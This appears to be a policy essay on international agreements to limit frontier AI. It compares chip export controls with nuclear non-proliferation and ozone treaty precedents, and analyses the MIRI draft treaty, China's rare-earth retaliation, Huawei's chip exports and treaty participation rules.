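Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements to study the civilian nuclear help that Kroenig had left out. He found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. The finding is controversial. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to it in *Correspondence*, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) disputes the link between civilian programmes and weapons. *Supply to Deny* argues that nuclear supply has also strengthened efforts to prevent proliferation. If Fuhrmann is right, though, members of an AI agreement would have to worry about ordinary commercial chips and training as well as help with frontier systems.

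### Why centrifuges escaped control

Enriching uranium for the first bombs took an enormous factory. Oak Ridge's main plant employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes these figures from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the 1960s a country could enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter atoms a bomb needs from the heavier ones. A few engineers and a few dozen technicians could then build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough material for one bomb a year.

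In 1960 American officials began working with West European allies to keep new centrifuge research secret and control exports, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. That year the American company Union Carbide estimated that building a centrifuge plant would take about five years for a highly industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for a partly industrial one such as Brazil, and eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt, which would also need foreign help (National Security Archive (2012)).

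A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people then learned to make all the parts and got a group of linked centrifuges working within 15 months. Even so, in 1964 the company lengthened its estimates of how long countries would need, to eight years for highly industrial countries and nine for partly industrial ones. Some knowledge of American work would cut these to five and seven. By these estimates, secrecy would delay a country with its own industry by only two or three years.

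Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, compared such forecasts with what happened. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins, a former British ambassador, notes in a review of the article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, that 13 of the 20 countries that built enrichment plants had no outside help. Kemp thinks technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines a country needs for a bomb have stayed the same since then, while most countries' engineering has improved.

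Centrifuge plants are also hard for inspectors to detect. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) calculate in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant. The older type of plant used 10,000 watts per square metre.

Kroenig asked whether help made countries more likely to get the bomb, while Kemp asked whether they could build centrifuges without it. Their findings seem to contradict each other, but both can be true because help can speed up a programme that would have succeeded anyway. Pakistan built its plant from stolen Dutch designs, and its scientist A. Q. Khan later sold the technology to Iran and Libya.

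Kemp would keep controls, which he thinks still put the best centrifuges out of reach and can add to the difficulties of governments that run research badly, as Libya's did. Jenkins adds that controls slow a country down by making it solve every problem itself. But most countries that mastered centrifuges never built a bomb, and Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into reducing other countries' reasons for wanting one.

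### Sanctions and dependence

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions against nuclear programmes have worked better than their poor record suggests, because the threat of losing trade and aid can deter a government from starting one. Congress made that threat credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. Governments that depended heavily on the United States then had good reason not to start a weapons programme, so Washington never had to punish them. The governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

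Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. The threat of American sanctions may not be the only reason. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller therefore also compared countries, and found in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) that after the late 1970s those dependent on the United States were less likely than others to pursue the bomb. His case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan suggest that a credible threat of sanctions can even stop an existing programme, if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk.

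By this reasoning, the threat of being cut off would work best on havens and on rich importers such as the Gulf states. It would probably deter them before they started, so an agreement might get no credit for it. A major power depends less on any one supplier, so it is the kind of state that goes ahead and accepts the sanctions, as China has done since 2022.

### Which precedent fits chips

For a country trying to copy them, AI chips are much more like Soviet microelectronics than like centrifuges. A 15-person team could master the centrifuge, but one EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. A centrifuge design from 1960 can still make material for a bomb, whereas a chip from a few years ago is already far behind Nvidia's latest. Large clusters are also harder to hide than centrifuge plants. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need about 35 megawatts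 before cooling, while Union Carbide thought a small centrifuge plant could run on four megawatts. But the difficulty of hiding clusters matters mostly for havens, because a major power that had openly rejected an agreement would have less reason to hide them.

If the members of an agreement keep improving their own chips and models, the holdout will probably stay several years behind despite smuggling and espionage, as the Soviet Union did under CoCom. If the members halt instead, the attempt to deny the Soviet Union uranium is a closer precedent, because the holdout needs only a fixed quantity of chips.

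Controls on uranium enrichment failed because engineers developed centrifuges, which made factories like Oak Ridge unnecessary, rather than because countries learned to copy those factories. Better algorithms could undermine chip controls in the same way. An AI developer that found a way to train dangerous systems with a few thousand ordinary chips could bypass the chokepoints in chipmaking.

The famous cases probably make denial look weaker than it is. People remember the Soviet test and TaihuLight because they were public surprises, but they have much less reason to remember a weapons programme that a government quietly decided not to start. CoCom, by contrast, may make denial look stronger than it is, since the Soviet economy would have struggled with computers anyway. None of the four targets had an electronics industry as large as China's is now, and the suppliers did not agree to restrain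 themselves in any of the cases.

| What suppliers denied | What the target had | Delay expected | Delay obtained | What the target needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore, to the Soviet Union | Its own deposits, German uranium, spies | Bomb in 1950–53 (US intelligence) or after 20 years (Groves) | Bomb in 1949; effect of the embargo unknown | A fixed amount |
| Computers, to the Soviet bloc | A large but badly run industry | About five years for each technology | A lag of three to ten years that lasted for decades, partly self-inflicted | To keep up with a moving leader |
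| Rocket-engine technology, to India | A design study, a small test programme, seven Russian engines | None stated; Indian officials expected to manage | Up to 20 years, only partly because of the denial | One working design |
| Intel processors, to four Chinese centres | Its own processor designs, access to foreign factories | None stated | About three years for Tianhe-2, none for China's fastest machine | Enough chips for one machine |

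## What a large holdout can do in return

A small haven that loses its suppliers can do little except look for new ones. A major power can also withhold goods that the suppliers need, or sell and rent its own chips to the havens that an agreement is meant to restrain. China has already retaliated against American chip controls, and Huawei has begun offering its AI chips abroad.

### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

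Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines, missiles and chipmaking machines. China had 91 per cent of the world's refining capacity for rare earths in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China also exports gallium, germanium and antimony, which makers of chips and weapons use.

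In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths.

Much wider controls followed in October 2025, covering five more rare earths, some technology for processing them, and certain battery materials and industrial diamonds. For the first time, they applied to foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. The United States has long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Exporters would also have needed case-by-case approval to supply rare earths for making advanced chips.

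China announced these controls ten days after the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. President Trump and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China paused the October controls for a year. China also paused its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. The United States paused its rule on half-owned companies for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points.

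Both governments kept most of their older controls. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths, and the United States still restricts memory and chipmaking tools. Retaliation seems to have made Washington shelve a new restriction, but it did not get the main existing ones lifted. Washington approved H200 sales a month after the truce, but Beijing probably had not wanted them, since it soon blocked the chips.

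### The response to the remote-access rule

On 9 November 2026, just before the truce ran out, China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls, but only until 10 January 2027. A week later the United States restricted remote access. The Associated Press reports that Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi there.

Beijing objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November but reached no new agreement on chips or rare earths.

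Five days after the meeting, China extended its other pause, on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, until 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), called the extension "continued goodwill and flexibility". But Beijing had originally paused both sets of controls for a year and was now extending the pauses by two months at a time. It could retaliate in January by letting them end.

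The threat has not stopped Washington from tightening its controls, since Washington issued the new rule when China could soon have cut off the minerals. But it may have slowed enforcement. Trump suggested that fear of a "blow up" with China might have delayed action against Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips.

A long ban on mineral exports would also weaken over time, as critics say chip controls do, because foreign buyers would pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Refining metals is simpler than EUV lithography, so they could probably replace China's refineries sooner than China could replace ASML. Chip suppliers would be in most danger during the first few years, before those refineries opened.

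Members of an agreement would also depend on China to different degrees, and Beijing could pressure them one at a time. In February 2026 it placed 20 Japanese companies and organisations, including Subaru, on a watch list for exports of goods with military uses. That dispute was not about chips, but Japan makes essential chipmaking tools, and China could offer to lift such restrictions if Japan resumed selling it those tools.

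### Huawei's offers abroad

By August 2026 Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell AI chips abroad without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 it approached buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia with a couple of thousand chips. It offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better 910C.

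Its most detailed known offer was to Egypt's government in August 2026. Huawei proposed to supply 1,408 of its Ascend 950DT chips for training AI and 600 more, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running it, and to finish the data centres in 12 months. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, thinks the offer was attractive because Egypt needs computing power quickly and Huawei would probably charge less than an American supplier.

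The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after Xi visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre with Nvidia chips and 200 megawatts of power (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Even if cooling and other equipment took half the power, the rest could run about 140,000 H100s. Huawei's 2,008 chips would together equal about 1,000 H100s at most.

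Malaysia's government has considered using Huawei's 910C chips for a national AI project worth about $494 million, but it had signed nothing by early September. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) doesn't give the number of chips. If Malaysia buys them, it would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Washington warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could break American export rules, and no government had yet publicly defied that warning.

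The November rule requires licences, so Washington can withhold Nvidia chips if Malaysia buys from Huawei. But the requirement also gives Malaysia a reason to want a supplier that doesn't need Washington's permission.

Huawei has got further with renting. In mid-November a cluster of 950DT chips for foreign customers opened in southern China at a cost of one billion yuan (about $150 million), according to the Russian report *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (ServerNews, 2026). At the recent price of 250,000 yuan per chip, that would buy no more than 4,000 chips. On 30 November Huawei's cloud business opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026). Huawei is also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei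 considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

A holdout like China can rent out its chips without sending them abroad. The government can then give them back to Chinese developers if it needs to, and foreign customs officers have no shipment to find.

### How many chips China could spare

Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can make. By May 2026, bulk orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had pushed up the price of Huawei's Ascend chips by about 20 per cent, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). While the shortage lasts, every chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. Huawei might still export a few thousand to win customers and show that it can compete with Nvidia.

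But a haven might not need many chips. The 1,408 training chips in the Egyptian bid, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI team's draft treaty, in about six weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 11 years. To finish that run in one year, a haven would need about 16,000 Ascend 950s, or roughly 1 per cent of the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026.

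The shortage therefore limits ordinary exports much more than it limits a deliberate decision to equip one haven. Beijing could order Huawei to set aside 1 per cent of its chips without much harm to Chinese developers. It has already accepted a larger loss of computing power by keeping out Nvidia's H200s.

Exports could become much larger after 2028 if Chinese memory production grows as planned. In Epoch AI's most favourable case, Huawei makes at least 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A twentieth of those, 600,000, could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in seven weeks if a single haven had them all. Chinese demand will grow too and may leave no surplus, but Huawei could sell its older chips abroad as Chinese customers moved to newer ones. Its next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip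 reign* (2026).

### Models that need no shipment

Chinese developers already supply havens with open-weight models that trail the best American ones by only a few months on public tests. A haven can adapt such a model with far less computing than it would need to train one from scratch.

The software for running these models on Chinese chips is also improving. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a free program for running models on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had already used the program in its own business. A haven can now get the model and the software from China for free, and rent the chips to run them.

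If members of an agreement halted development while China stayed outside, every new model China published would give havens a better starting point. Members could ban these models at home but could not stop China from publishing them. If China joined, it could stop new releases, though havens would keep the models they had already downloaded. China might also stop publishing models without joining, if it decided that they had become too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

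### Who decides whether havens get chips

Refusing chips to a haven works only if nobody else will supply them. China undermined the embargo on Russia most for goods it could make in large quantities, such as machine tools. AI chips are still scarce in China. If they become plentiful, members of an agreement may find it as hard to keep chips from a haven as it was to keep machine tools from Russia.

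Beijing might choose not to supply havens with chips, because a dangerous AI system built in one could threaten China too. It might prefer to rent them computing, so that it could monitor them and cut them off. But governments are not always cautious about such risks. China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology from it.

Members could try to outbid the holdout, as Washington did in Egypt. In July 2026 Washington also gave the United Arab Emirates the same preferential access to American chips that close US allies have, according to Adeli. Both offers put more computing power in other countries, which conflicts with the aim of an agreement to limit AI. Members would have to supervise how the chips were used, and a government that wanted to avoid supervision might still prefer Huawei.

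If the United States were the holdout, havens would have a much larger source of computing. American companies dominate the world market for rented computing, and they could serve havens without exporting any chips. The members could slow those companies' growth by refusing them Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, but existing American data centres would be enough to supply many havens.

An embargo on small states is therefore reliable only while every major power that could supply them either belongs to the agreement or has its own reasons to refuse. If one such power stays outside and is willing to sell, a small state can buy the chips it can't make.

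## Agreements that count the strongest powers in

If no embargo can reliably restrain a major power, and that power can supply any haven it likes, an agreement could instead require the strongest states to be founding members. The members would then use supplier control only against states that such control can restrain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has worked out this approach in detail.

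### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits would apply to training runs and the chips that could perform them.

| Activity | Rule |
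|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |

The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous system, so they left a margin for error and for improvements in algorithms.

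The limit on chips backs up the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The team calculates that they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The earlier figure of five years assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic and a lower share of peak speed. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models, while inspectors checked that they weren't training new ones.

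Supplier control could not impose such a low limit on China, because the 8,192 Ascend chips in China Telecom's cluster could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. The limit would hold in China only if Beijing agreed to it or was forced to comply.

### How long a partial halt would last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China halted too, but the two countries did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". These rough estimates from late 2025 are for reaching the current frontier, not superintelligence.

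The first estimate still looks reasonable, since Chinese models trail American ones by three to ten months, depending on the test. The second is harder to check because it depends on which country comes next and how many chips it can buy. The crossing-time formula shows roughly which factors matter. Suppose the strongest outsider has a fiftieth of the computing it needs.

| What the United States and China do | Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in the outsider's computing | Crossing time |
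|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, but keep selling chips | 3 | 2 | 2.2 years |
| Halt and stop selling chips | 3 | 1 (none) | 3.6 years |
| Also stop most research on algorithms | 1.5 | 1 (none) | 9.6 years |

The starting gap is hypothetical, but the comparison shows why China's membership would be so valuable. China is the only country outside the American-led supply chain with a large AI chip industry, and its developers publish many of their methods. If China didn't join, it could sell chips to the outsider and keep improving the algorithms that everyone uses. With China in the agreement, the members could attempt what the last row describes.

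The draft does restrict research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that without those restrictions, its limits on chips would soon become useless. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, members would have to cut the 16-chip limit by two-thirds each year to keep the same protection. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit.

MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that cooperation with China might be unnecessary if strict chip controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, because the United States could then control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least for a while. A lead of less than a year gives the United States little time to carry out that plan.

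Scher and Thiergart also point out that export controls can make an agreement easier to verify, because they concentrate chips in fewer countries. If small states were denied chips now, fewer governments would therefore need to consent to an agreement later.

### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and its members would be the United States and China, "initially and perhaps ultimately", according to MIRI's *Summary*. Both would have to agree to every decision, and either could veto proposals from the technical body that manages inspections. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in any member state would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

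*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-seat council that decided most matters by majority, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The newer draft gives China and the United States more reason to join, but it weakens inspections. A majority of the old council could have ordered a surprise inspection of a site in either country, but under the new rules each could block inspections of its own territory. To make up for this, the newer draft relies on each country's intelligence services and gives both countries full access to what the technical body learns.

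Taiwan complicates the plan, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The draft's sales rules are strictest for non-members, which would face a presumption of denial for both AI chips and the tools to make them. Members could normally buy chips from one another, as long as the technical body tracked them. Sales of chipmaking tools would need the council's consent even between members, and the council would weigh the risk that the buyer would later withdraw. The draft is stricter about tools because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing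 them for much longer. Without the consent rule, a state could join, build a chip industry with foreign tools, and then leave.

This rule may be the hardest part of the draft for China to accept. Washington could keep blocking ASML's sales after China joined. The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and how to make them, which would hold back much of China's effort to catch up. In return, China could buy Nvidia chips for its monitored sites, but Beijing turned away H200s in 2026 to protect its own chipmakers, so it would probably want something more valuable.

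If China did accept these terms, though, the agreement would restrain its chip industry in a way that an embargo cannot. Refusing to sell lithography machines gives Chinese engineers more reason to build their own. As a member, China would have promised to limit that work and to let inspectors into its factories.

MIRI has collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, going back to 2017, showing willingness to engage on global AI governance. Accepting American inspectors in Huawei's data centres would be a much bigger step. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

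### Why states wait for one another

No world government exists to force a state to join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers staying to leaving, given how the others would respond. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* separates this problem of participation from the problem of compliance. A state is bound only by treaties it belongs to, so it can escape any treaty obligation by withdrawing. Barrett concludes that a penalty large enough to keep a state from leaving will also deter it from cheating, and that negotiators should work out what they can enforce before they argue about targets.

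A small example shows how hard participation can be. Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that halts loses 5 units but gives each of the ten states, including itself, a benefit of 2 units.

| States that halt | Net gain to each state that halts | Gain to each state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

All ten states would do best if everyone halted. But in a group of four, a member that left would gain 6 instead of 3, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to keep halting. A group of three is stable because if one member left, the other two would lose by halting and would quit too, so the first would gain nothing. Voluntary cooperation therefore settles at three states, and most of the possible benefit is lost.

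A *minimum-participation clause* is meant to solve this by binding nobody until a certain number of states, or certain named states, have ratified the treaty. If the clause requires all ten, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 15, so each has good reason to ratify. But the other states may not stick to the clause. If nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could still gain 13 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the tenth would gain 18 without halting.

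Barrett stresses that governments can and do renegotiate in this way, which limits how many can sustain full cooperation. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998), that limit is below three countries for some problems and at least 200 for others.

In a halt on dangerous AI, unlike in this example, nine states would give up a lot for little protection if a tenth could still build the dangerous system. So they would mean it if they said they wouldn't start without the tenth. But this applies only if the tenth could build the system despite being refused chips, and few havens could do that soon.

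An experiment in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* supports keeping the list short. Players voted on how many members an agreement needed before it took effect. The rule worked very well when the best result required everyone. When it required only some of the players, they often deliberately blocked profitable agreements, perhaps because they thought it unfair that others would benefit for free.

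An AI agreement should therefore name the states that supplier control cannot restrain as required members, and let the rest join later. None of the MIRI draft's 15 articles sets a condition for entry into force, but its council cannot act without both the United States and China, so in practice both must join.

### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, used a longer list. Its negotiators wanted to include every country that might build a bomb, so they required ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations.

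India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, objecting to a clause that made its consent a condition for the treaty to enter into force. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China signed but has not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000, then withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The treaty is still not in force, thirty years after it opened for signature.

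The treaty has probably done some good anyway. Between 1999 and 2024 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon, and the signatories have built a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

A stalled AI agreement would lose more of its monitoring than a stalled nuclear test ban. Seismologists can detect an underground nuclear explosion from another continent, but a satellite can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. The MIRI draft depends on people and equipment inside data centres, and states are unlikely to accept them before the agreement binds their rivals too.

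### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had an easier condition for taking effect. It needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, and it took effect in January 1989. The first 46 members included all the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

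Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Barrett argues that the threat to do this was credible because carrying it out also served the members' interests. Without the restrictions, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, and the members' sacrifice would have achieved less. The same reasoning applies to a halt on AI work, since developers and investors would move to any country that still allowed it and could get chips.

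China and India had less to fear from the Montreal Protocol's trade limits than small countries did, because they had large home markets and could make the controlled chemicals themselves. They wanted help with the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million for its first three years and promised to raise it to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like other developing countries, they also got later deadlines. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* notes that these deadlines were binding.

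Barrett doubts that payments alone can sustain a treaty, because someone then has to make the rich countries pay. He thinks the money made joining attractive to poorer countries and made it fair to threaten those that refused.

An AI agreement could similarly combine benefits for members with trade restrictions on non-members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer members access to the coalition's supervised computing and help poorer members with the costs, while banning imports of AI services from non-members. This could work well on havens, but China would need a much larger offer. One phase of its chip investment fund has about $47 billion, nearly 200 times the amount promised for the ozone fund.

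Ozone was also an easier problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that industry had reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, and most countries expected the benefits of acting to exceed the costs. A government that gave up frontier AI would have no substitute for the military and economic advantages it might have gained, and it would have to believe that the danger outweighed them.

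The protocol's method of counting would not suit AI either. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing, China 10 per cent and all other states 18 per cent. An agreement that required states with 85 per cent of the total could take effect without China, because the rest of the world has 90 per cent. It could not take effect with only the United States and China, which together have 82 per cent. An agreement can avoid this problem by naming the states that must join before it takes effect.

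### A veto for each essential state

Naming a state as a required participant gives it power over the others. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* warns that a country with enough bargaining power can use negotiations over the clause to free-ride. China could demand ASML's machines, or concessions over Taiwan, in exchange for signing. The United States could insist on a higher training limit that suited its companies. Either could also stall while its developers kept working.

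With two states on the list, there are fewer to satisfy than with 44. Each would also have something to lose by stalling, because the other would keep developing AI too. That pressure works only if both governments fear the technology, since a government that expects to win the race would be happy to let negotiations fail.

Another answer is to let states waive the condition. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, set demanding conditions for entering into force, but each state could waive them for itself. By 1969 the treaty was in force among the states that had waived them. A waiver suits measures that help even when a major power is absent, such as tracking chip sales or keeping chips from havens. It suits a halt less well, because states that halted early would be gambling that China or the United States would follow.

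Staged entry separates these two kinds of obligation, as in the recent Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in 2019 after 20 countries had ratified it, but its restrictions on trade with non-members start only in 2033, and only if at least 70 countries have ratified it. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* explains that the trade measure is meant to increase the pressure on the remaining countries to join once participation passes a threshold.

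Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path for AI:

- The United States and China promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and begin tracking chips.
- They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
- They negotiate limits and test methods of inspection on each other's chips.
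- The full agreement takes effect, including the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

Neither country would have to stop frontier training until the last of these steps, and by then both would know whether the inspections worked. The earlier steps would be useful even if the process then stalled. But the steps take time. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years of preparation a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 does today. The members might then need a much lower ceiling than the one they had started negotiating.

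### A member that leaves

Even a founding member can withdraw. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. In 2019, the United States left a 1987 treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of violating it. It also withdrew from the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. An American withdrawal from an AI agreement would be more dangerous than a Chinese one, since the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China.

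The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice before a state withdraws, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that refused could use the year to train AI models instead. With a year's worth of Huawei's chips, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

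Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving so many chips in existence is dangerous. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories, a state that later left the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to discourage a rush to build superintelligence.

The draft also tries to limit what a member would have if it withdrew. The council could cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that factories replaced old chips without building up a large surplus. Members could also release chipmaking tools in stages, as a buyer's record of inspections grew longer. These measures would work well for a country that joined without a chip industry, but they would do less about China's existing factories. China could also veto a cap it thought too low.

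Stronger safeguards are possible, though the draft omits them. American and Chinese officials could install switches that would permanently shut down each other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several members to keep working. Members could also put their largest clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. But secure controls inside the chips are still years away, and each government would have to trust its rival not to switch off its data centres during an unrelated dispute.

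A major power could still leave the agreement. But if it had complied for five years first, it would have trained nothing above 10^24 FLOP in that time, whereas a holdout under an embargo can keep training with whatever chips it has. The other members would also know where the departing power's large clusters were and how many chips its factories could make.

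## Agreements that plan for a major power outside

An agreement that needs both the United States and China may never start, because either can refuse. Other designs go ahead without one of them. In some, members use control of the chip supply to hold the absent power back or persuade it to join. In others, members threaten to sabotage its AI projects, or accept that it will catch up and plan for that date.

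### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a suppliers' club modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts its members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't comply with international safeguards. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of leading AI chips to a state unless a new International AI Agency found that the state met its safeguards. To qualify, a state would have to regulate its frontier developers and track its chips.

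The club would need only the few countries that control the chokepoints. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear-related goods that supplier states control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The rules would also not affect most trade, since only about one chip in 400,000 is a leading AI chip.

Belfield would build the system in stages. Six large companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would first report every transfer of leading chips to a registry. Auditors would then check the records, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Later chips would have built-in controls, such as location checks. Members would withhold chips from every state outside the safeguards only in the last stage.

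China would probably be one of those states. Belfield considers admitting it to the agency but thinks a body of American allies is more likely, given hostility between the US and China, China's objections to chip controls and fears of Chinese spying. The agreement would therefore start with its strongest outsider already cut off from chips. But China could regain access by complying, which Belfield argues makes his proposal less antagonistic than the existing controls.

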